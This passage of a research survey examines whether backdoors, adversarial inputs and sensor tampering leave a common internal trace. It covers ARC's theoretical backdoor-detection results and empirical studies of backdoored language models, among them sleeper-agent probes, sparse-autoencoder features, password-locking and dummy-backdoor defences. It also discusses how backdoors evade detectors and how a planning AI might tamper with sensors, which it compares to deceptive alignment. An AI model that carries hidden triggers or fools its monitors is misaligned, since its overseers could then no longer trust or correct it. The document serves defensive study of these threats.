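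Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to $f$ before the trigger is drawn. If inputs are uniformly random, $f$ almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger. The only function in the class that then returns 1 on the trigger is the one whose special string is the trigger, so the defender can reject whenever the function returns 1.

This restriction is a real limitation because attackers who plant backdoors usually choose their own trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern. Christiano and colleagues impose it because an attacker free to choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

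In another respect, a defender at runtime has an easier task than someone who checks a model before using it, because the trigger is part of the input. The earlier check has no suspicious input to start from. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formulates it as a question with two layers: is there a patch such that every image carrying it gets the target label? Christiano and colleagues avoid this version of the task because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that an attacker can make a backdoored model computationally indistinguishable from the original.

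### Defence by relearning and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The functions with one special string have a VC dimension of 1. They can return either 0 or 1 on any one string, but no function in the class returns 1 on two. Christiano and colleagues prove that

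$$1-15d\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{the defender's best chance of winning} \;\le\; 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$$

as long as these bounds stay above one half. Defence therefore succeeds reliably when the share of changed inputs is small compared with $1/d$.

In the proof, the defender relearns the function. For example, if the class has $d=100$ and the attacker may change one input in 100,000, the defender runs the given function on a random sample of 20,000 inputs and uses the answers to predict what it should return on the suspicious input. On an unaltered function, a classical prediction method errs at most about 0.5% of the time. The chance that the sample includes an input the attacker changed is at most 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20%. The defender repeats this with, say, 2,000 fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer,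 the defender rejects.

Voting almost eliminates the risk from unlucky samples, because the samples are independent. It can't eliminate the prediction method's own errors, since some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. With both sources of error included, the defender wrongly rejects a clean pair at most 1% of the time and misses a backdoor at most about 2% of the time, so it wins at least 98.5% of games.

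The upper bound comes from classes that are too flexible. If a class can produce every pattern of answers on 100 inputs, flipping one answer gives another function that is just as natural as the original, so the defender has no reason to suspect one over the other. A backdoor is detectable in this game only because the attacker has to use a function that is unusual for its class. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee covers only backdoors that fire extremely rarely.

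This defence provides very little evidence about internal signatures, because the defender uses the function's answers and never examines how it computes them. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that starts from the given function, draws a random function from its neighbourhood and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but they hope that practical approximations, such as small random changes to a network's weights, will need less computation and be closer to a test of mechanism.

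### Where efficient defence fails

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is false by constructing a class of random functions that are too irregular to learn, in which each program contains an explicit exception for one input. The defender only has to read the program and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

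Under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all circuits whose size is polynomial in $n$. An attacker can disguise such a circuit so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

Backdoors in arbitrary circuits therefore have no universal signature that an efficient detector could find, because a detector that found it would win the game. This counts against a common signature even before we consider adversarial inputs and tampering. However, the theorem is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although they think it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

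*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) covers backdoors that an attacker installs through training. Its theorem applies only to efficiently learnable classes, but training is itself a learning algorithm, so it presumably can't install a rule for recognising triggers that no efficient algorithm could learn. If so, the checkerboard in a poisoned image classifier is a much easier target than the disguised circuit.

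Christiano and colleagues leave open an intermediate case of circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with $n$. These are equivalent to polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Under a standard assumption, these circuits can't be learned efficiently, so a defence would have to rely on something other than relearning. The question still appears to be open in late 2026.

### A signature in decision trees

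Backdoors provably leave an internal trace in at least one natural class of functions, decision trees. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches according to its value, and returns the 0 or 1 stored at the leaf it reaches. The defender counts how many different bits the tree tested on the way to the leaf and rejects the input if the count is high.

Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and let the inputs be uniformly random. Each new bit sends half of the inputs each way, so a leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $1/2^k$ of them. No more than 1,000 leaves can lie at depth 20 or below, and each of them receives at most $1/2^{20}$ of the inputs. Together they receive at most

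$$\frac{1000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.00095,$$

or about 0.1%. An alarm set at depth 20 will therefore go off for at most about one normal input in 1,000.

To see why the trigger sets it off, consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as the trigger in the original tree and also reach the same leaf as the trigger in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on every one of these inputs. If the trigger's leaf has depth $k$ in the original and $k^*$ in the backdoored tree, then fixing at most $k+k^*$ bits is enough to guarantee that an input is in this group. The group therefore makes up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs, and the attacker may change only a share $\varepsilon$:

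$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker chose the original tree before the random draw, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that $k$ is 19 or less. If $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^{-39}$, or about one input in 550 billion, then $k^*$ must be at least 20, and the alarm goes off. A backdoor that fires on a single 50-bit string changes a far smaller fraction of inputs than that. A tree can single out a few inputs only by checking many bits, which adds to its depth.

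The defender needs no examples of backdoors and no trusted set, and the test takes about as long as running the tree once. Within this class, a deep leaf is, in the strict sense, a common signature of rare backdoors. But a deep leaf is a sign that the tree has applied a very specific rule, and a tree with no backdoor could have such a rule for a rare disease. The theorem holds despite these false alarms because uniformly random inputs seldom reach deep leaves. If a hospital started to admit many patients with the disease, the test would keep raising false alarms.

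An adversarial input doesn't have to reach a deep leaf either. If the first bit a tree tests has little to do with the right answer, flipping that bit could send an input to a shallow leaf with the wrong label. So even in the setting where backdoors have a provable signature, adversarial inputs need not share it.

### A backdoor made of ordinary steps

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer on the given input, as the depth test does. A similar test for Boolean formulas made of AND and OR gates checks the pair of bits entering each gate and flags the input if any pair is rare for that gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test.

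With four bits, the original function is $x_4 \wedge x_3$, which returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version is

$$f^* = \big(((x_1 \vee (x_4 \wedge x_2)) \wedge x_2) \vee (x_4 \wedge x_3)\big) \wedge x_3.$$

The two functions agree on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. They differ on the trigger, 1110, for which the original returns 0 and the backdoored formula returns 1. The table shows how the trigger passes through the six gates.

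| Gate | Pair of bits it receives on 1110 | Share of random inputs that produce this pair |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1 = x_4 \wedge x_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| $g_2 = x_1 \vee g_1$ | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| $g_3 = g_2 \wedge x_2$ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| $g_4 = x_4 \wedge x_3$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| $g_5 = g_3 \vee g_4$ | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| $g_6 = g_5 \wedge x_3$ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

Every gate in the formula receives each possible input pair at least 1/8 of the time, so nothing here looks unusual. A four-bit trigger isn't very rare either, but the construction works for any length. With 30 bits, the trigger is about one input in a billion, and the 1/8 minimum still holds at every gate.

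Examining all the gates together doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each input produces a unique pattern across the gates and every input is equally rare.

Rewriting the formula makes the backdoor easier to detect. By the distributive law, $f^*$ is equivalent to $(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_4 \wedge x_3)$. In the 30-bit version, the first bracket contains 29 bits and equals 1 for only about one input in 540 million, so a detector would flag it immediately. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might start with such a rewriting step. The example also makes the worry about levels of description precise. Both versions compute the same function and have the same backdoor, but the trace is visible at individual gates in only one.

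### Why the theorems stop at backdoors

All of these guarantees require two functions that nearly always agree and a suspicious input drawn from the distribution of normal inputs. The perturbed panda meets neither condition, since there is only one classifier and the attacker has searched for an input that fools it. A defender could still train new classifiers on the model's answers to ordinary photographs and let them vote on the panda, but the theorem doesn't limit how often they would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues remark that adversarial examples can be seen as backdoor triggers for which the attacker must find a similar input rather than a model with similar outputs. They cite work by Bubeck and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues, which found that defence against adversarial inputs is likewise statistically possible but computationally hard. This similarity in difficulty doesn't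 imply that the two attacks leave a similar trace inside the model.

Even if voting worked perfectly, it could miss tampered measurements. The model's prediction in the vault case is correct, so any good relearned model will make the same prediction, and the defender will accept.

ARC's own interest was in deception. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoor trigger to the moment when a model that behaved well in training stops cooperating. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results apply to deception only as far as this analogy holds. They point out that the moment arises from the training data and the model's architecture rather than being drawn at random. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying here because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better, but have few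 examples.

### Can distinct mechanisms always be told apart?

For tampering, ARC's hopes depended on a much broader conjecture, that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano guesses there is maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of this is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He wanted to pursue it anyway because the payoff would be so large.

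His best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. Fermat's primality test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and most composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If $p$ is a prime that doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For the three factors of 561, the exponents $p-1$ are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them happen to divide 560:

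$$560 = 2\times 280 = 10\times 56 = 16\times 35.$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each factor that doesn't divide $a$, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If a factor does divide $a$, then $a^{561}$ and $a$ both leave remainder 0. Either way, $a^{561}-a$ is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. A prime $n$ also passes, because its only prime factor is $n$ itself and $n-1$ divides $n-1$.

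In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a prediction that the cameras will show a good outcome. Primes correspond to outcomes that really are good, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone who tests random numbers may never find one. But if an AI searches for a large number that passes the test and has another property that is rare among primes and common among composites, it may well find a Carmichael number. In the same way, a planner that searches for actions with good predicted camera images could find one that involves tampering.

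Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which uses the fact that, for an odd prime $n$, only 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by $n$. With $a=2$ and $n=561$, the test starts with the exponent 560 and keeps halving it. The remainder of $2^{560}$ is 1, as it would be for a prime, and so is the remainder of $2^{280}$. But the remainder of $2^{140}$ is 67, and $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$. So 561 can't be prime, because 67 is neither 1 nor 560.

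This gives the conjecture some support, because two mechanisms that looked the same to one test turned out to be distinguishable. Christiano knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. He was still sceptical. The claim covers every circuit, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for it. A counterexample is also hard to recognise when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms".

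He also doubted that a training process that had found Fermat's test would find a better one. Nobody knows an automatic way to turn Fermat's test into a stronger one, and mathematicians knew it long before anyone found a reliable test in the 1970s. Similarly, a network could learn to predict camera images well even if nobody could train a detector for tampering. Interpretability wouldn't help if no efficient detector existed.

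Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish a common signature, because the efficient tests it guarantees for each pair of mechanisms could have nothing in common. The Rabin–Miller test separates primes from Carmichael numbers but doesn't help find checkerboards. If the conjecture is false, ARC would need to use some further property of tampering. It could, for example, make sensors so robust that random actions can't fool them, then look for signs that the AI is deliberately trying to. This fix would be specific to tampering and would offer little against adversarial inputs such as a perturbed image of a panda.

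The conjecture, too, appears to be unsettled in late 2026, and ARC now states its aims differently. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. According to a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and no longer accepts some logical facts as brute regularities. If ARC succeeds, researchers will have much better material for comparing mechanisms, but that would not by itself prove that they can always tell two mechanisms apart.

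### Outliers depend on the coordinates

Looking for a common departure from normal data may be no safer than looking for a common signature, because whether a point counts as an outlier can depend on how the data is written down. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows this for detectors that know the exact probability density of normal data and flag points where it is low. Stretching or squeezing the scale around a point changes the density there.

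Suppose a single activation $x$ lies between 0 and 1 on trusted inputs, with density $2x$, so high values are more common than low ones. One researcher records $x$ and another records $z = x^4$. The change loses no information, because each value of $x$ corresponds to exactly one value of $z$. The table compares an input with $x=0.1$ to one with $x=1$. Each Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and spread of the recorded quantity.

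| Measure | Input with $x=0.1$ | Input with $x=1$ | More anomalous input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of $x$ | 0.2 | 2 | $x=0.1$ |
| Density of $z$ | 50 | 0.5 | $x=1$ |
| Mahalanobis distance in $x$ | 2.40 | 1.41 | $x=0.1$ |
| Mahalanobis distance in $z$ | 1.12 | 2.24 | $x=1$ |

The same two inputs have swapped places by both measures. Le Lan and Dinh prove that such swaps are possible in general. For continuous data, under mild conditions, some reversible change of coordinates will give every point any density we choose. In two or more dimensions, another such change can exchange the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even forcing a representation to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, doesn't determine which points are outliers.

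Distance depends on the choice of coordinates, which weakens any claim that backdoors, adversarial inputs and tampering form one category because they are all far from normal. One of them might be close to normal in other coordinates. A network's coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, since later layers compute with the activations as they are, but the choice of layer or feature dictionary can still change distances in much the same way. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any reversible linear change of coordinates, provided the researcher refits it.

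Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumptions explicit. For example, one can divide the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution that represents anomalies. Stretching the scale changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to guess in advance how the anomalies are distributed, and a background suited to checkerboards may be a poor one for vault programs. Le Lan and Dinh also cite a concurrent result that no test beats chance against a completely unspecified outlier distribution, so a detector needs a more specific description of anomalies than "not normal".

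### What normal examples alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to recognise anomalies from normal examples only. The algorithm doesn't know which anomalies it will face, so it has to succeed for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in some family. This is impossible if the family includes every possible pair, because the two distributions may overlap and the normal examples don't reveal what the anomalies will be.

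Detection isn't always learnable when the distributions don't overlap, either. If a trusted set contains cats and dogs and the next picture is a fox, foxes might be normal animals that the sample missed, or they might be the anomaly. The trusted set could be identical in both cases. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the set of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

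*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that non-overlap is insufficient, even if the algorithm can collect as many examples as the particular case requires. But a simple rule works if every anomaly lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from everything normal. The rule accepts a new input if it is within $\tau$ of a trusted example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the trusted set grows. If the normal region also has a limited diameter, one can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

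These results apply to any kind of anomaly, including all three here, but they are about distance, not mechanism. In the backdoor game, a low VC dimension guarantees a good defence. Garov and Chaudhuri use a related notion of VC dimension for pairs of distributions, but find a family of dimension 1 in which detection from normal examples is impossible. The defender in the game does better because the suspicious function belongs to a known class and agrees with the original almost everywhere, so its answer on a normal input is predictable.

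A known gap would be enough to justify a common departure, but whether the gap exists depends on the network and the layer, and no theorem guarantees it. The guarantee also assumes that normal cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the trusted set. In the vault benchmark they don't, so the rule would flag an honest program that is more than $\tau$ from every trusted one, however large the trusted set became.

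## Experiments on backdoors: do different triggers leave the same trace?

Backdoors are the easiest of the three anomalies to study in bulk, because a researcher can plant as many as needed in copies of one network and compare them. They are also where a common signature is most likely to appear. If each backdoor leaves a different trace, a single trace is unlikely to cover adversarial inputs and tampered measurements as well.

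### From spectral signatures to sleeper-agent probes

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 defences against backdoors, the earliest from 2018. One of the earliest, spectral signatures, looks for poisoned images in a classifier's training data. For each label, the defender collects the activations of all the images with that label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and discards the images that lie farthest out along it. Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides each label's activations into two groups and flags the smaller one as possibly poisoned.

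Suppose 95 of 100 images labelled "airplane" are clean, with activations centred on (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each coordinate, while five carry a trigger and land near (0, 10). The five raise the variance of the second coordinate to almost 6, so the method picks that coordinate as the direction of greatest variance, and the five stand out along it. But if clean airplanes had a variance of 9 in the first coordinate, the method would pick that one and miss the poisoned images. The defender also has to find the direction again for every model and label. The method's success therefore shows that poisoned images differ from clean ones, but not that they differ in the same way from one model to the next.

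*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters of this kind work against many attacks that stamp a patch on mislabelled images. Classical defences often work poorly against triggers that vary from image to image and backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. Published results probably also overstate how well the defences work. Over 73% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review were tested on the small benchmarks MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of the papers included the harder ImageNet-1K. When the reviewers retested a selection, the results did not carry over to harder datasets.

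*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that backdoors can leave different traces even when they all serve the same purpose. In some of the image classifiers tested, triggered images formed a separate group, and in others they mixed with the clean ones. The final layer also varied, although in every backdoored model it has to score the target label above all the others whenever the trigger appears. Some models had larger weights for the target label, one with a blended trigger had a larger constant term instead, and in others only the shape of the weight distribution was unusual. The resulting scanner combines several indicators. Across 20 types of trigger, it caught 97.17% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 0.95% of clean ones.

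Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) gave much stronger grounds for expecting a signature. Anthropic had trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to write vulnerable code or insult the user. The researchers paired a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference in activations as a direction. Scores along that direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with AUROCs above 0.99, even though the question mentioned neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The method worked for several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic's explanation was that these models very prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour, and do so along a single direction.

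However, both behaviours were obviously bad, and the researchers computed the direction separately in each model. Other detectors also do well in easy conditions. Keenan and colleagues found that several activation-based methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned thoroughly. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on a wider range of backdoors, most of them not obviously dangerous. Its average AUROC was between 0.396 and 0.672, depending on the model.

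### Five features that recur

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a shared trace without assuming that it had anything to do with danger. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and to a backdoored copy, and rewrote both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $i$ they computed the average shift

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\right],$$

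where $z_i(p)$ is the feature's strength on prompt $p$. Since the prompts are identical, any shift must come from the changed weights. The researchers kept the ten features with the largest shifts, up or down.

They did this in Qwen3-8B for three source backdoors. "Jailbreak" makes the model comply with harmful requests, "watching" makes it produce a fixed threatening phrase, and "password-locking" makes it refuse to work unless the prompt contains a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

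Random overlap can't explain this. Three random lists of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would have roughly a one in 200 chance of sharing a single feature. But the lists aren't random, because ranking by the raw size of the shift favours features that are usually strong. Some features may also shift with any fine-tuning.

### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the five features affect the model's behavior, Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each one from the activations on triggered prompts and added it to the activations on clean prompts. They included four backdoors they had not used to choose the features. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, another makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a certain country, and two make it misjudge the sentiment of a text. One of the sentiment backdoors was created by fine-tuning and the other by BadEdit,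 a method that edits the weights directly.

The first number in each cell below is the percentage by which suppressing the feature reduces the backdoor's success rate. The second is the percentage of clean prompts that produce the target behaviour when the feature is amplified.

| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
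|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

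Suppressing a feature can greatly weaken backdoors that were not used to select it. For example, suppressing F25828 eliminates triggered refusals and cuts the unsafe country advice by 81%. But no single feature stops every backdoor when suppressed. F25828 has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, while F33881 almost removes that backdoor but barely affects "watching". The weight-edited backdoor responds weakly to suppression of any of the five features. The backdoors seem to leave a loose cluster of overlapping traces, which some philosophers accept as a natural kind, rather than share a single direction.

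Unlike the usual backdoor, password-locking makes the abnormal behaviour the default, and the trigger switches it off. Amplifying F3459 or F40485 unlocked the model on every clean prompt, so amplification has the same effect as the trigger here too. But suppressing these features when the password was present never brought the lock back, so the password can evidently unlock the model without them.

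Strong steering can also disrupt a model's behavior without touching any backdoor mechanism, so the steering results need a comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues provide two, both using directions in the raw activations. The first is the average difference between triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. Subtracting it cut jailbreaks by 79.8% and refusals by 77.0% but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor. The second is the rebuilt sleeper-agent probe. Adding its direction flipped the sentiment on 100% of clean prompts in both sentiment models, but subtracting it reduced triggered flips by at most 3.8%. Flipped sentiment is apparently easy to induce, so F3459's 89% on that test is weak evidence. Suppression is a harder test, and on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor the best sparse features clearly beat both directions.

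Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the shared features while fine-tuning on the poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's success rate was then 3.03% instead of 95%, and the country backdoor's was 2.02% instead of 89%. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate hardly changed, at 29.20% instead of 32.32%. General knowledge scores stayed about the same. It remains unclear whether blocking these directions hinders backdoors in particular or new learning of any kind. A comparison with randomly chosen directions could have shown which.

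### Detecting backdoors the classifier has not seen

Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers on the jailbreak backdoor, using the ten features it had shifted most, and then applied them to other backdoors. The features correspond across models because each backdoor was in its own copy of the same base model. The researchers tested each backdoor with 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean ones, which they made by deleting the trigger. The last column below averages the paper's results for the other five fine-tuned backdoors, which the classifiers had not been trained on.

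| Model | Best single feature | Classifier, as reported | Same classifier, unseen backdoors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.558 |

The reported classifier scores are somewhat inflated. Each is the better of two classifiers for that model, a random forest or a support vector machine. The average includes the jailbreak backdoor itself but excludes the weight-edited backdoor, on which both classifiers and the best single feature scored 0.523, close to chance. On unseen backdoors alone, scores range from about 0.56 to 0.79. The detectors do transfer in most of the models, but their scores are far below the 0.99 of the sleeper-agent probes.

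Mahmoud and colleagues don't say how they chose the feature in the "best single feature" column. If they picked it after seeing the scores, luck would have raised the results. With 100 prompts of each type, a useless feature's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of ten independent useless features would therefore score about 0.56 on average, and the best of 16,000 about 0.66. So luck can't explain most of the column, though it could account for much of the 0.697. A more serious problem is that the best feature may differ for each backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the right one, and different features for different backdoors would not be a common signature. The classifier is a fairer test because its features were fixed before it was tested on the new backdoors.

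The sleeper-agent probe does not always outperform cruder methods. In Qwen3-32B, a version carried over from the jailbreak model scored 0.698, ahead of the classifier's 0.662. In the two Gemma models, the classifier beat the carried-over probe by about 0.07 to 0.09.

### What the features might encode

One possibility is that the features represent harmful compliance, since two of the backdoors produce it. Results for Llama-3.1-8B fit the broader idea that they represent compliance in general. A classifier trained on a trigger that makes the model comply scored 0.982 on password-locking, where the trigger also makes the model comply, but 0.288 on the backdoor that makes it refuse. A score so far below 0.5 means that triggered refusals mostly lie on the opposite side from triggered compliance. However, the classifier scored 0.801 on the refusal backdoor in Gemma-3-12B and 0.895 in Qwen3-8B.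 Suppressing F25828 in Qwen3-8B also reduced both jailbreaks and refusals, which should not happen if the feature represents compliance. The sleeper-agent probe's poor performance also counts against the idea that the features represent wrongdoing in general.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in jailbreak backdoors, the trigger moves the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of benign requests, so the model processes the request as harmless and answers it. If so, a detector that measures distance from ordinary prompts could score the triggered request as less suspicious than the same request without the trigger.

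Mahmoud and colleagues prefer to call the features a switch into whatever mode of behaviour the attacker has installed. This explains why amplifying one feature can produce sentiment errors in one copy of the model and unsafe advice in another, and it also explains password-locking. But the switch is missing from a class they call inductive backdoors. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features did not respond strongly or give reliable control. Two other features, both specialised in Hebrew text and content related to Israel, did.

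The features could also be a by-product of fine-tuning itself. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Mahmoud and colleagues selected the features by comparing fine-tuned models with an untouched one, and all but one of the backdoors in their main tests came from the same type of fine-tuning. The shared features did worst on the exception, the weight-edited backdoor, as we would expect if fine-tuning produced them. But the inductive backdoor also came from fine-tuning and didn't use them. The detection test also compares triggered and clean prompts within the same fine-tuned model, so a trace that fine-tuning left equally on both could not separate them.

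Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to fine-tune the same model on similar data with no backdoor, rank the shifted features in the same way, and see whether the same five turn up. They also don't report a comparison with random features. Their detection test includes no harmless but unusual inputs, such as clean prompts with an equally odd phrase in place of the trigger.

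### Backdoors with the same purpose

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer a narrower account, in which backdoors resemble one another when they serve the same purpose. They measured the average change in activations when a trigger is added to a prompt,

$$\text{TAC}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(x \text{ with trigger } t) - h(x)\right],$$

and compared the changes for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. All the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, Biblical or Shakespearean style, and particular sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and still 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. In the early layers it varied much more, presumably because a nonsense word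 and a Shakespearean sentence have little in common until the model starts to turn them into an answer.

The researchers then used this resemblance to remove backdoors they treated as unknown. They planted a dummy backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of a backdoor with a Shakespearean trigger fell from 92.93% to 7.07%, and that of one with a random string fell from 83.84% to 1.01%. Ordinary refusal training without a dummy only reduced them to 87.88% and 57.58%. But using a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult barely weakened a jailbreak backdoor. The common mechanism therefore seems to belong to getting past refusals rather than to backdoors in general.

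Some of the resemblance may also come from the triggers' odd wording, since training a model on one strange word can evidently make it respond to others. Before the researchers planted the dummy, the model whose planted trigger was a random string already answered 33.33% of harmful requests with "BadMagic", compared with about 5% without any trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

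In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also disables others with different purposes. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three uncommon words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, changed its sentiment or letter case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or its counterpart for Alice. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Further training without any triggers left all eight working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain this.

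The two fixed-sentence backdoors, Alice and Bob, survived when almost all the others were removed. Bouger and colleagues warn that a model might just learn to ignore three odd words in a row, since all their triggers have that form. But that should have disabled Alice and Bob too, so their survival suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

To see why removing one backdoor weakens others, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each component of the network changed during each removal. A removal weakened another backdoor more when its profile of changes was closer to the profile for removing that backdoor directly, with average rank correlations of 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models. This is good evidence that related backdoors depend on the same components, but it doesn't show that they shift activations in the same direction, because the profiles record only the size of each change.

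According to Iwahana and colleagues, Li and Kim (2026) go further towards a general signature. They plant several synthetic backdoors, find the channels that change consistently across them, and suppress those channels to remove unknown backdoors. The dummy backdoor's failure across tasks suggests that the choice of synthetic backdoors could matter a great deal.

### Traces that the experiment creates

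*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the best evidence for a universal trace. The researchers planted two new backdoors in a model that already had one, triggered by "Current year: 2024". The new backdoors had different triggers and a different target output. In the final layer, prompts with the old trigger then clustered with prompts containing the new ones, well away from normal prompts. Retraining the model to answer normally when the new triggers appeared also removed the original, unknown backdoor. Across their experiments, the average attack success rate fell to 4.41%.

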